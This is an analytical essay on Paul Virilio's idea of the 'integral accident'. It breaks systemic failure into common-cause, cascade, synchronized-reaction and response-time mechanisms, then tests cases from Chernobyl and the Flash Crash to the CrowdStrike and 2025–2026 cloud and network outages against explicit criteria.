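After the Kosovo war, Virilio told Armitage that the integral accident would replace war as the continuation of politics by other means. He thought the victims of a breakdown would be unable to tell whether it was an accident or sabotage by an army. His example was Galaxy IV, an American satellite that slipped out of position in May 1998 and cut off the pagers of some 40 million people. In the 1998 book he asks whether this was an accident or a full-scale test of information warfare, and answers that nobody can be sure. Engineers later attributed the failure to tin whiskers that had short-circuited the satellite's control processor. People may well be unable to tell an accident from an attack on the day it happens, which is dangerous if they have missiles, but an investigation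 can often settle the question afterward.

The vaguest version concerns the mind. In another extract from the 1995 article in Elon University's database, Virilio predicts that people will live in a physical and a virtual reality at once and suffer a "loss of orientation" in both. The 2002 essay adds a "knowledge accident", a philosophical catastrophe that he expected genetic engineering to cause. It also describes an accident to history, in which events that used to follow one another now pile up like cars on a highway before anyone has time to interpret them.

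Virilio liked to call the integral accident "the accident of accidents", an old phrase about time that he correctly credited to Epicurus in 1995. Epicurus meant that time belongs to things such as day and night, or motion and rest, which are themselves only accidents of bodies. Virilio applied the phrase to disaster instead, and used it as a superlative, like "king of kings".

### The three bombs

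Virilio pairs the integral accident with a related concept, the information bomb. Armitage, in *The Theorist of Speed*, gives the English wording of the definition: the atom bomb uses radioactivity to smash matter, and the information bomb uses "the interactivity of information to shatter peace". Virilio repeated for years that interactivity is to information what radioactivity is to energy.

Virilio's analogy with radioactivity does not fit, because in radioactive decay each atom breaks up independently of its neighbors. A better analogy is the chain reaction inside a nuclear bomb, in which the splitting of one atom releases neutrons that split others. This describes a panic or a computer virus fairly well, and it is useful to ask of them how many further failures each failure causes.

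Virilio said he got the idea from Albert Einstein. In the 1995 article, as Elon University reproduces it, he wrote that Einstein had spoken of a second, electronic bomb in the 1950s. In the book three years later, he wrote that Einstein had named three bombs (atomic, information and demographic) "at the beginning of the 1960s". Einstein died in April 1955, and the book gives no source for the remark, so the idea can't rest on his authority.

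Virilio was also unsure what the information bomb does. In 1995 he thought its effects were already visible in mass unemployment and in companies moving their operations elsewhere. In 1998 he called the integral accident the detonator of the information bomb. A year later, talking to Armitage about Kosovo, he reversed the order, saying that the information bomb causes the integral accident, whereas an atomic bomb causes a specific one.

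Within a few pages of *La bombe informatique*, the third bomb changes from Einstein's population bomb to a genetic bomb. Virilio suggests that on a crowded planet the genetics industry will not stop at curing patients or helping infertile couples. He expects it to bring back selective breeding, with a new model of human being who deserves to survive and an old model who doesn't. He treats the genetic and information bombs as a single weapons system because decoding the genome takes computers. This is a moral warning about what people may deliberately do to one another, rather than about accidents in the ordinary sense, such as a laboratory releasing an engineered virus by mistake.

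### The synchronization of emotions

In the 2002 essay, Virilio argued that the standardization of opinion had begun in the nineteenth century and that live television was now synchronizing emotions. People who used to arrive at similar opinions over weeks, with time to argue, would now have the same feeling in the same minute. He compared the viewers to the chorus of a Greek tragedy, with whole continents in place of the theater at Epidaurus. He expected this to lead to resentment against whoever had caused a disaster and, in the case of terrorism, to imitation.

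The idea became more important in Virilio's late work. *Virilio's Parting Song* (Karatzogianni and Robinson, 2019) explains that in *The Administration of Fear* (2012), speed acts on society through people's feelings, and that this is especially dangerous when fear, panic and hatred go viral. In *The Threat of the First Global Civil War* (Virilio and de Kerckhove, 2004), Virilio insists that the problem is living in global rather than local time, not bad journalism, and that losing distance is in a way losing politics.

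The timing of a panic matters. If a million people take fright on different days and each buys an extra bag of rice, the shops restock and nobody notices. If they all do it on the same day, the shelves empty, which frightens more people. But Virilio offered no evidence that viewers feel the same thing. Pictures of a bombing can bring grief in one country and celebration in another. A safer claim is that live media synchronize attention, and that feelings and actions sometimes follow.

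### Which versions can anyone test?

Two of the versions are testable. Investigators can check whether an event hit many countries within the same few hours, provided somebody specifies beforehand how many countries, how few hours and how much damage. They can also trace a chain reaction link by link and ask whether the later disasters would have happened without the earlier ones. The synchronization of emotions is testable where it shows in behavior, such as bank withdrawals or rice sales.

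Virilio's forecast of an ecological end of modernity has no date, so it could come true, but no number of years without it would prove him wrong. Damage to the sense of reality is even harder to test. There is no agreed measure of it, and if it happens to everyone at once, researchers have no unaffected group for comparison. They could compare places that got the internet early with places that got it late, but that would test for a local and gradual effect, which is not what Virilio described.

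Virilio sometimes made even the testable versions impossible to refute. He was fond of the French revolutionary Saint-Just's saying that people who can be oppressed are oppressed already, and he told Armitage it shows that the possibility is already the reality. By that rule, every conceivable catastrophe would count as an actual one. But he didn't apply the rule consistently. In 1995, in the passage that Elon University quotes, he wrote that nobody had yet seen the generalized accident, which treats it as an event that either happens or doesn't.

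Virilio admitted to Der Derian that the only comparison available for the integral accident was a stock-market crash, and that it was not sufficient. He made a better comparison in the Kosovo interview, to what people at the stock exchange call systemic risk, the danger that trouble in one institution will bring down many others. Economists have studied how this works.

### Four ways to fail together

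Virilio's claim can be divided into four mechanisms of systemic risk, drawn from engineering and economics: common-cause failure, cascade, similar reactions to the same signal, and the loss of time to respond. Virilio never made this division and would probably have disliked it, since he preferred to see one large event. It is still useful because each mechanism leaves different traces and requires a different remedy.

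In a **common-cause failure**, several units fail at once because they share a part, a supplier, an update or a flaw, even if they have no contact with each other. The year 2000 problem, which Virilio cited in 1998 as a possible global accident, was of this kind. Programmers all over the world had stored years as two digits to save space, and clocks everywhere would reach the year 2000 within a day of each other.

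Suppose a hospital has three backup generators, each with a 0.01 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But suppose a tenth of each generator's failures come from a cause that disables all three together, such as contaminated fuel from a shared tank. That cause has a probability of 0.001. Each generator's other failures have a probability of 0.009 and are independent, so the chance that they disable all three is 0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009, or less than one in a million. The chance that all three fail is therefore about one in a thousand, roughly a thousand times higher than before, even though each generator is as reliable as it was.

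A fourth generator barely helps:

| Share of failures with a common cause | All three fail | All four fail |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 9,900 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

The extra generator makes the hospital a hundred times safer only if the generators have no shared cause of failure. If they have even a small one, the extra generator adds almost nothing, and the money would be better spent on a second fuel tank. The same calculation applies to companies that keep copies of their data in three places but run the same software in all of them. People can sincerely believe the one-in-a-million figure because each generator passes its own test, and testing them one at a time won't reveal the shared tank.

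In a **cascade**, a failure spreads from one unit to the next because the units depend on one another. The total damage depends mostly on how many further failures each failure causes on average. If that average is 0.5, one initial fault leads to 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, or two failures in all. At 0.9 the total is ten, and at 0.99 it is a hundred. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and the cascade may continue until nothing is left to fail. So a system can become ten times more dangerous, as it does between 0.9 and 0.99, without any part becoming less reliable. This is the mechanism behind Virilio's chain reaction, though speed changes only how soon the damage arrives, not the total.

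Even if nothing breaks, a disaster can happen when many people or machines react alike to the same news, though each reaction is sensible on its own. Suppose a bank has 10,000 depositors with equal balances, each with a 2% chance of withdrawing everything on a given day. If they decide independently, about 200 will come, rarely more than 30 or so above or below that, so cash for 300 should be enough. If they all read the same rumor and one in ten acts on it, 1,000 will come and the bank will run out. The synchronization of emotions works this way, as do trading programs that all sell when a price falls below the same level.

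The three mechanisms often combine. For example, a shared flaw can stop some machines, their work can then overload others, and the news can make everyone withdraw at once. Investigators still have to separate the mechanisms to learn what would have prevented the disaster. Using several suppliers helps against common causes and spare capacity helps against cascades, but neither does much to stop a rumor.

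**Loss of time to respond.** This makes each of the others worse, and it is where Virilio's theory of speed does the most work.

### When only a brake set in advance will help

To stop a failure while it is spreading, people have to detect it, decide what to do and act. If the failure does its damage faster than they can do all three, only a brake set in advance can stop it.

If a fault starts in one computer and spreads to twice as many every minute, it will reach about 33,000 machines by the time operators have taken five minutes to notice it, five to decide what to do and five to act. If practice cuts their total time to ten minutes, the fault will reach only about 1,000. But if it doubles every ten seconds, it will pass a million machines in three minutes and twenty seconds, and it will no longer matter whether the operators take ten minutes or fifteen.

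So the speed of a failure matters relative to the speed of the response, and Virilio's absolute limit, the speed of light, matters less than he thought. A signal can cross the world in a fraction of a second but cause damage slowly enough for a committee to deal with it. A disease can spread within weeks, before a government that takes months to decide has acted.

Fuses are brakes of this kind, and so are rules that require a software update to go to 1% of machines first and to halt if those machines crash. In *La bombe informatique*, Virilio mentions the "circuit breakers" that stock exchanges installed after the crash of 1987, which suspend trading when prices fall too far. He adds that they did not prevent the Asian crash ten years later. He is right, but they can't stop a crisis whose causes lie outside the exchange. A circuit breaker gives traders the delay that reasoning requires, which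 Virilio said real time had taken from them.

Because a preset brake follows a rule, it may trip on a false alarm or do nothing about a failure that its designers didn't foresee. It may also share a fault with the system it protects, so that both could fail at once, as with the generators.

Virilio claims that speed destroys freedom. In the 1998 book he says that each increase in speed takes away some of our power to act and leaves us with the power to react. He is right about a failure that lasts three minutes, when we can't even react. But somebody chose where to put the brake and when it should trip, perhaps years before and with plenty of time to argue about it. People are still free to act, but only earlier, and often fewer of them have that freedom. Virilio noticed this too, and asked in the same book whether we were about to give way to the authority of machines "and of those who program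 them". In extracts from the 1995 article in Elon University's *Speed and Information*, he had warned of a clash between the dictatorship of speed and representative democracy. A parliament has no time to vote during a three-minute failure, but it can decide the rule for the brake beforehand if someone asks it to.

### What else the network carries

The same connections that spread failures also spread warnings, repairs and aid. Virilio himself reports that when the Galaxy IV satellite failed, the American radio network NPR used the internet to get back in touch with some of its 600 local stations. He took this as a reminder of the internet's military origins, but it is better evidence that one network can make up for the loss of another. The internet worked as a backup because it did not run through Galaxy IV, whereas a second channel on the satellite would have failed too.

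Warnings help most when they travel faster than the danger. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka. Instruments had recorded the earthquake within minutes, but nobody had built a system to alert people on the beaches, and tens of thousands died there. More connection and speed would have saved many of them. Afterward, live pictures moved people around the world to give money, a synchronization of emotions that Virilio's account leaves out.

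The advantage disappears when the failure travels through the network itself, because a warning then travels no faster than the failure and may depend on lines that have gone down. The network can still help with some repairs. A software company can send a correction to every customer as fast as it sent the fault, but a computer that won't start can't download it, so somebody has to go to each machine.

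Whether connection is worth the risk depends on how often the whole network fails. Suppose ten towns each have a power plant that breaks down one day in a hundred. Unconnected, the towns have a combined total of about 36 days without power a year. If they link their plants and keep enough power in reserve, each town can borrow power when its own plant fails, which prevents these blackouts. But a fault in the link can now black out all ten towns at once. Counting only the total days without power across the towns, the link is worth having if this happens on fewer than about three and a half days a year.

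But a blackout in all ten towns at once does more harm than ten separate blackouts in single towns, because no neighbor has power and can send generators or take in patients. If a day of total blackout does ten times as much harm as the simple count implies, the link is worth having only if such days come less often than about once every three years. If the towns could never recover from one, no everyday convenience would make up for it. Engineers can estimate these numbers for a regional power grid because grids fail fairly often, but they have almost no record to go on for a failure of the world's payment systems or of the internet as a whole.

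## Has an integral accident ever happened?

Virilio named several events that he considered integral accidents or close to it. Some better candidates came later, a few after his death. Whether any of these events counts depends on how strict the criteria are, so it helps to set them before looking at the cases.

### Four tests

An event passes if the answer to all of these questions is yes:

1. Reach: did it seriously disrupt life or work in at least ten countries on three continents?
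2. Timing: did most of the disruption begin within 24 hours?
3. Spread: did the failure pass from the kind of system where it started to other kinds, for example from computers to hospitals?
4. Permanence: a year later, had people still failed to undo most of the damage?

The criteria of reach and timing come from Virilio's idea of an accident that strikes the whole world at once, and spread comes from his idea of a chain reaction. He didn't address permanence, but without that criterion a website outage lasting one afternoon might count. The numerical thresholds are arbitrary. Ten countries is a low threshold for something that Virilio once thought could stop the life of a continent. Allowing 48 hours instead of 24 would change only the result for the 1987 crash.

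### The stock market in 1987 and 2008

In 1996 Virilio told Carlos Oliveira that the stock market crash of 1987 was "a possible symptom" of the coming global accident. The Dow Jones index of American shares lost 22.6% on Monday, October 19, still its largest one-day percentage loss. Hong Kong and London had fallen before New York opened, and Tokyo and Sydney dropped sharply on Tuesday. In 1988 the economist Richard Roll compared 23 national markets and found that all of them fell in October 1987, 19 by more than a fifth.

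Many American funds were using "portfolio insurance", a computerized rule for selling index futures (contracts whose value follows a share index) as prices fell. Each round of selling pushed prices lower, which triggered another. This seems to fit Virilio's theory, since many sellers were reacting alike to one signal. But Roll also found that markets with heavy computer-directed trading fell less, on average, than markets without it. The programs probably deepened the fall in New York, but they can't explain why Australian shares lost a quarter of their value in a day.

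The damage stayed mostly inside finance. The American economy kept growing for nearly three more years, and the Dow passed its old peak in August 1989. Regulators also had time to learn from the crash, which in this respect was more like a train crash than an integral accident. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees American futures markets, ordered a study eight days after the crash and had an interim report less than two weeks after that, according to its final report (CFTC, 1988). Futures exchanges adopted limits on price movements in response, according to *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a guide to the rules by the law firm Sidley.

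Virilio was bolder about the financial crisis of 2008. That October he told Courtois and Guerrin that it was "the perfect 'integral accident'" because its effects spread so widely. When they objected that the crash hadn't killed anyone, he said its victims were the hundreds of thousands of people who were going to lose their homes. Two years later he gave Dumoucel a simpler reason for the label, which was that market crashes trigger other accidents. The 2008 crash fits that definition better than the 1987 crash, which triggered few others.

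The 2008 crisis did spread from one system to another. Bad mortgages in the United States weakened banks, the banks stopped lending, trade shrank, and factory workers lost their jobs in countries whose banks owned few American mortgages. World output fell in 2009. But the crisis spread slowly at first. The French bank BNP Paribas froze three of its funds in August 2007 because it could no longer value the American mortgages they held, and Lehman Brothers did not go bankrupt until September 2008. Governments had thirteen months in between to act. Panic moved quickly in the worst weeks, but lack of time doesn't explain what governments failed to do in the year before.

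### Chernobyl

Virilio also told Courtois and Guerrin that Chernobyl had opened an era of global accidents with long-term consequences. The reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test on April 26, 1986. Winds carried fallout over much of Europe, and instruments detected traces across the Northern Hemisphere.

Instruments detected fallout from Chernobyl across much of Europe, but most of the harm was in what are now Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. About 30 people died within a few months. The authorities eventually moved some 350,000 people out of contaminated areas, and thousands of people who were children at the time later developed thyroid cancer. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies and the three countries' governments estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people. Other estimates are much higher. Farther away, the British government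 restricted the sale of sheep from some Welsh hills until 2012.

Chernobyl strongly supports Virilio's claim about permanence, but it is weak evidence for everything that made the integral accident a new kind of accident. The power station's three other reactors were all running again by the end of 1987, and the last of them shut down only in December 2000.

So "global" has changed its meaning here, from striking everywhere at once to crossing borders and lasting a long time. Fabbri's obituary in Radical Philosophy applies the label even more broadly, to the 1976 accident at Seveso, near Milan, where a chemical plant released a cloud of dioxin. The accident was serious and changed European safety law, but the cloud covered only a few towns. If Seveso was an integral accident, then almost any bad industrial accident is one.

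### September 11

Virilio told Dumoucel about September 11, 2001, "It's not an event, it's an accident." He gave a better description in the same interview, saying that a gun is a weapon by function, while a bottle or an airliner becomes a weapon by "destination", when somebody uses it as one. The hijackers had turned civilian planes into a bomb. This is right, but it is hard to square with calling the result an accident, because nineteen men planned it. Calling it an accident also draws attention away from the most useful questions, such as who did it and who might have stopped them.

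Virilio was thinking of the audience. In *Ground Zero* (2002) he described viewers who thought they were watching a disaster movie until they changed channels and found the same pictures on all of them. This was an example of what he called the synchronization of emotions. He told Courtois and Guerrin that the Indian Ocean tsunami had also caused it.

The September 11 attacks took place in New York, Virginia and Pennsylvania, where four planes crashed within about 80 minutes and almost 3,000 people died. Live television made the attacks a worldwide experience within the hour, but watching an event does not make it happen where the viewer is. Hundreds of millions of people watched the first Moon landing live, and nobody would say it took place all over the world. Some effects elsewhere were direct. For example, the United States closed its airspace for about two days, and Canadian airports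 took in more than 200 diverted flights. Most of the lasting effects, including the war in Afghanistan, followed from decisions that governments made over weeks and years.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in 36 minutes. This event fits Virilio's idea of an accident too fast for people to stop better than anything on his own list. The trouble began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Staff of the CFTC and of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, published a joint report that September. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, reproduced the report's main narrative and examined the E-mini trades.

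At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself in case the shares it owned lost value. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the order was filled.

The rule was flawed because heavy trading doesn't mean there are many buyers. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds and hold very little for long, bought some of the contracts and then passed them back and forth among themselves. According to the joint report, in one stretch of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. The program counted all of this as volume. Over the whole episode, volume per minute was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day, so selling 9% of it meant selling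 nearly eight times as many contracts per minute.

Other traders spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling the corresponding shares. Meanwhile, buyers were withdrawing, as many firms had programmed their systems to pause if prices moved too sharply so that someone could check the data. By 2:45:28 there were offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. According to testimony from CME Group, which runs the exchange, sales of just 1,100 contracts took the futures price down 12.75 points in about half a second.

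That plunge triggered an automatic safeguard, and the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders, but no order could go through. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then rose. It had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and it gained 6.4% in the next 23, leaving it about 1% above its 2:32 level.

Some individual shares had larger price swings. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later canceled those trades.

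The two kinds of pause had opposite effects. When each firm paused on its own, it withdrew its buy orders, which left fewer buyers for everyone else. The exchange's pause stopped sellers too, so buyers had time to place orders before trading resumed. Automatic pauses can therefore make a fall in prices worse if each firm has its own.

The five-second pause may get a little too much credit for ending the fall. A pause triggered when the price is falling fastest will tend to come near the bottom, so the price might have turned anyway. But Kirilenko and colleagues thought the pause had worked and recommended more short pauses like it.

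Kirilenko and colleagues also concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. They took the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could get to them, and sold what they held when buyers were scarce. Only 16 of the 15,422 accounts that traded that day belonged to this group, and they accounted for about 29% of the volume, down from 34% over the previous three days. The later journal version reports that their pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. Together with the slower market makers, they never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

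Some dispute the joint report's emphasis on one large seller. American prosecutors later blamed part of the imbalance on Navinder Sarao, a London trader who pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing large orders he meant to cancel. Whatever the cause, the crash stayed in American markets and ended before they closed.

### CrowdStrike

The American security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, software that looks for attackers from inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a mistake can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 Universal Time on July 19, 2024, the company sent its customers' Windows machines a small file describing new attack techniques. The file required Falcon to check 21 pieces of information, but the part of the program that did the checking received only 20. When it looked for the last one, it read memory past the end of its input, and Windows crashed.

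According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, nobody caught this because earlier files allowed any value in the 21st position, so the program never had to read it. The company's checking tool was also written on the assumption that all 21 values would be supplied.

Engineers withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, in Microsoft's estimate, or less than 1% of all computers running Windows. Macs and Linux machines kept working. Buyers of this kind of software are large organizations, so the crashed machines included computers at check-in desks, banks and hospitals. Airlines canceled more than 5,000 flights that day. Delta had trouble matching its crews to its planes again afterward and canceled about 7,000 flights over five days.

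In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Jeffrey Tully and colleagues examined internet scans of 2,232 American hospitals and found that services had gone down at 759 of them. Roughly a fifth of the failed services they could identify were directly involved in patient care, such as those providing access to records and medical scans. The method can't prove that CrowdStrike's file caused every failure, and the company rejected the study, but the timing makes the file the most likely cause of most of them.

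Repair was slow because the affected machines crashed again each time they started, usually before they could download a correction. Somebody had to start each one in recovery mode and delete the file. Many companies had encrypted their disks, so that person also needed a 48-digit key for each machine, and some companies kept the keys on servers that had crashed too. If each machine took 15 minutes, repairing all 8.5 million would take over two million hours, or about a thousand years of full-time work for one person. Thousands of technicians did it in days, and CrowdStrike said that about 99% of its customers' Windows machines were back by July 29.

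The CrowdStrike failure is the clearest common-cause failure on the list, and the closest any computer failure has come to what Virilio described. A single company crashed computers on every inhabited continent in under two hours. This was also easy to prevent. Customers could delay new versions of CrowdStrike's program, but not these small files, which went to everyone at once. If the company had sent the file to 1% of the machines first and waited an hour, only about 85,000 would have crashed. It now releases such files in stages.

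### The cloud outages of 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to a large part of the internet. Late on October 19, 2025, Pacific time, the address of one of its main databases in northern Virginia disappeared from the internet's directory. Amazon's post-mortem traces this to the programs that keep the directory up to date. Amazon ran several copies of them so that one could take over if another failed. One copy, running unusually late, replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy was clearing out old lists at that moment and deleted the one that had just been put in place. The failure required two copies running at once, so the backup arrangement made it possible.

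Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the trouble lasted about 14. The system that starts new virtual machines depended on the missing database, and when the database came back, so much work was waiting that the system kept falling further behind. Amazon's engineers had no established procedure for this and had to work out the recovery as they went. Snapchat, the messaging service Signal and several British banks were among the customers that went down. Amazon's data centers elsewhere mostly kept running, but many companies, including some in London, relied on the ones in Virginia for something essential.

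Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites and filters out attacks, had its own failure on November 18. Engineers changed the permissions on a database, which unintentionally doubled the size of a file that helps the network recognize bots. The file then exceeded a limit in the software that reads it, and the software crashed. Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes, and for a while some versions were good and some bad, so the service kept recovering and failing again. The engineers first suspected an attack. Virilio had expected accidents to be confused with attacks, but here the confusion lasted only until the engineers found the file. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

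Cloudflare's engineers could replace the bad file remotely because their machines were still running and reachable, while CrowdStrike's customers had to fix theirs in person. Repairs took hours for Cloudflare and days for CrowdStrike's customers because of this difference in access, not because of how fast each fault had spread.

On December 5 Cloudflare failed again, for about 25 minutes, affecting 28% of the web traffic it handles. Its engineers were making changes to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They made one of these changes through a system that updates the whole network within seconds instead of in stages.

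Writing in *Real Life*, Loeb called the October 2021 outages at Facebook and AWS "warnings from the future" and asked readers to imagine them as permanent. The 2025 post-mortems give little reason to expect a permanent outage. In each case the data and hardware survived, and the engineers only needed to find out what had gone wrong. A permanent outage would require an event that also destroyed the backups.

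### Seven outages in a week

Between November 11 and 17, 2026, so many well-known systems failed that people started to look for a single culprit. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, a report for the Associated Press, went through them:

- On November 11, Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook and Teams, failed around the world. The company found a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer.
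- On November 13, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years.
- On November 16, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments, and United Airlines held its flights because of a system outage of its own.
- On November 17, an internal update interrupted some of Apple's services, guests could not sign in to Marriott's website and app, and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down during maintenance.

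The companies and the government said there was no evidence of an attack or of any link among the outages. Most of them were reporting on themselves, so their statements aren't conclusive, but the causes they gave have little in common.

The explanation for the FAA's ground stop developed over time. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) cited sources who blamed an update to the network that connects the air traffic control system. The FAA then pointed to a flood of data from two sites, according to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). By December, the explanation was an incompatibility between two router models, made worse by a switch from copper to fiber, according to AiSeek's *FAA ground stop on Nov. 13 disrupted about 18,000 flights* (2026), a digest of other reports. These could all be parts of the same sequence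 of events, and none of them connects the ground stop to Microsoft or JPMorgan.

The ground stop was also a decision. The FAA says in its Q&A page, *Nationwide Ground Stop*, that it stopped the flights "out of an abundance of caution". Thousands of people spent the evening in airports because a safety measure had worked.

Whether coincidence plausibly explains seven outages in seven days depends on how often outages this noticeable usually happen, which nobody seems to have counted. If they happen independently and average two a week, the chance of seven or more in any given week is about 0.45%, and the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 21%. If they average only one a week, the chance for the year is less than half a percent. Media attention also affects the count, since trouble signing in to Marriott's website would not have made the national news in a quiet month.

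AI was indirectly linked to at least the NSA outage. In October, AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and the authorities urged everyone to install the fixes quickly. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including the NSA's, had not come back up after this patching. On the day of the NSA outage, the authorities issued another urgent advisory, for a flaw in Java that a security startup had found with AI. Microsoft said that AI had played no part in its outage, though it didn't say what its summer fix had been for.

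Normally a company would test a patch before installing it everywhere, but attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. Google reported that same month that criminals were using AI to do this. Each day of testing leaves a company exposed for another day, and as attackers get faster, there is less time for the kind of staged release that would have spared CrowdStrike's customers. In November 2026, AI put many organizations under this pressure at once without causing a shared failure, though according to Clayton, one of them had an outage as a result. If this pressure matters, outages should cluster in the weeks after major security alerts, which researchers could check.

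In the Fortune commentary *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) finds the outages scarier because they weren't attacks. This is partly right, since nobody can deter or arrest a latent defect. But a defect, unlike an attacker, doesn't adapt to engineers' fixes.

### The year 2000

The best-known forecast of a worldwide accident, the year 2000 problem, had an exact date. Programs that read 2000 as 1900 might miscalculate anything from an interest payment to a delivery schedule. The American computer scientist Bob Bemer had warned about it in print in 1971. Governments and companies spent roughly $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs, and very little happened on January 1, 2000.

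Loeb, who was writing his dissertation on the episode, thinks people remember it as a joke because the repairs succeeded. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the money was wasted. He pointed out that countries, small firms and schools that had done little came through about as well as those that had done a lot.

Quiggin's comparison is serious but not quite fair, because the places that did little still benefited from others' work. An Italian firm that bought its software from Microsoft or IBM got the same corrected versions as an American one. Many of these places also had fewer computers to go wrong, or could wait for something to break and then fix it.

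The flaw was real. In the mid-1990s a grocer in Michigan found that its new cash registers crashed when customers paid with credit cards that expired in 2000. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer that nobody had properly corrected miscalculated pregnant women's ages after the new year, and about 150 of them received incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff didn't discover the error until May. Such failures would have been far more common without the repairs to banks and payment systems. But Quiggin is probably right that fear and consultants' fees had much to do with the predictions of falling planes and dead power grids, since even countries that had barely prepared didn't lose power.

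The year 2000 problem also would not have struck everywhere at once. Midnight reached New Zealand 18 hours before New York, and many programs that worked with future dates had already failed one at a time in earlier years. Because the date was known, programmers had decades to respond, which made the shared flaw much less dangerous than one that arrives without warning, as CrowdStrike's did.

### The results

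None of these events passes all four tests. CrowdStrike fails only on permanence, and the 2008 financial crisis fails only on timing. This may be because the failures that spread fastest were in software or prices, and people can reload a program or cancel a trade. Homes, jobs and farmland are much harder to restore, but they tend to be lost more slowly, or in one place. An accident that passed every test would probably have to start in software and then destroy something physical that takes years to replace, such as the large transformers in power grids.

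| Event | Ten countries on three continents? | Within 24 hours? | Spread to other kinds of system? | Mostly not undone after a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | no, mainly three countries | no, over days | yes | yes |
| Stock market crash, 1987 | yes | no, about two days | no | partly |
| Year 2000 problem | no | no | no | no, with a few exceptions |
| September 11, 2001 | no, though people watched everywhere | yes | yes | yes |
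| Financial crisis, 2008 | yes | no, more than a year | yes | yes |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | no | yes | no, only between markets | no |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| AWS, October 2025 | yes | yes | partly | no |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | yes | yes | partly | no |
| Outages of November 2026 | only Microsoft's | no, a week | no | no |

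## Is speed the cause, or are money and power?

Companies chose the speed in both the Flash Crash and the CrowdStrike failure. A mutual fund company picked a program that sold without regard to price, and CrowdStrike chose to send files to every customer at once. Several of Virilio's critics think he paid too little attention to such choices. In their view, he explained accidents by how fast things move but should also have asked who makes them move that fast and what they earn from it.

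### Speed without wealth

In *Accidentology*, the sociologist Steve Matthewman (2013) assesses Virilio's theory using the Flash Crash, one of the events that suit it best. He credits Virilio with drawing attention to the accidents that threaten closely connected societies, but argues that Virilio preferred suggestion to evidence and so ended up with grand theories about "general conditions that do not exist". He adds that Virilio overlooked how regularly the economic system itself produces accidents and crises, because he wrote a political economy of speed but not of wealth.

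The Flash Crash fits this criticism. Only a handful of trading accounts had extreme speed that day, and their owners had paid for it. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a cable between Chicago, where the futures trade, and the stock exchanges around New York. It cost about $300 million, and its straighter route cut the round trip from about 16 milliseconds to 13. Traders wanted those three milliseconds because whoever first sees a price change in Chicago can trade in New York before the price there catches up. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim later found that the median opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, while the profit on each stayed about the same, so competing on speed changed who made the profit without reducing it.

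In *The Communication of Capital*, Manzerolle and Kjøsen similarly explain the speed of digital media through Marx's idea of circulation time, which is roughly the time between finishing a product and having the money from its sale to use again. Suppose a company has $1 million and earns 5% each time the money goes around. At four times a year, it earns $200,000. If faster orders and payments raise that to eight, it earns $400,000 without raising prices or cutting wages. On this account, owners buy speed, and the accidents that come with it may harm other people.

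Virilio would not have disputed much of this. He told Armitage that speed and riches were "totally linked", and that he loathed the monopolies of Microsoft and Time Warner. *Dromoeconomics*, by Armitage and Graham, opens with his remark on British zero-hours contracts, under which the company supplies a mobile phone and the worker comes running when it rings. The company can use the phone to give orders and the worker can't, even though the signal travels equally fast in both directions.

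He also had the beginnings of an economic theory, which he called "turbo-capitalism" in his late interviews. As Karatzogianni and Robinson explain it, companies keep goods moving instead of storing them, markets crash because confidence takes time to build, and banks grow until nobody can bail them out. Virilio even thought that speed would end competition, since rivals need time to anticipate and respond to each other. The point about storage is sound, because a factory with no spare parts stops as soon as a delivery fails. The point about banks is weaker, because banks also grow through mergers and because investors lend cheaply to a bank they expect the government to rescue.

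These remarks answer the charge that Virilio ignored wealth, but they make a different problem worse. He thought the ranking of people by wealth copied the ranking by speed. If the rich are always the fastest, the rankings can't show whether speed or wealth does the damage. Telling them apart would require cases where richer people aren't faster, and Virilio didn't look for any.

### Does technology set its own pace?

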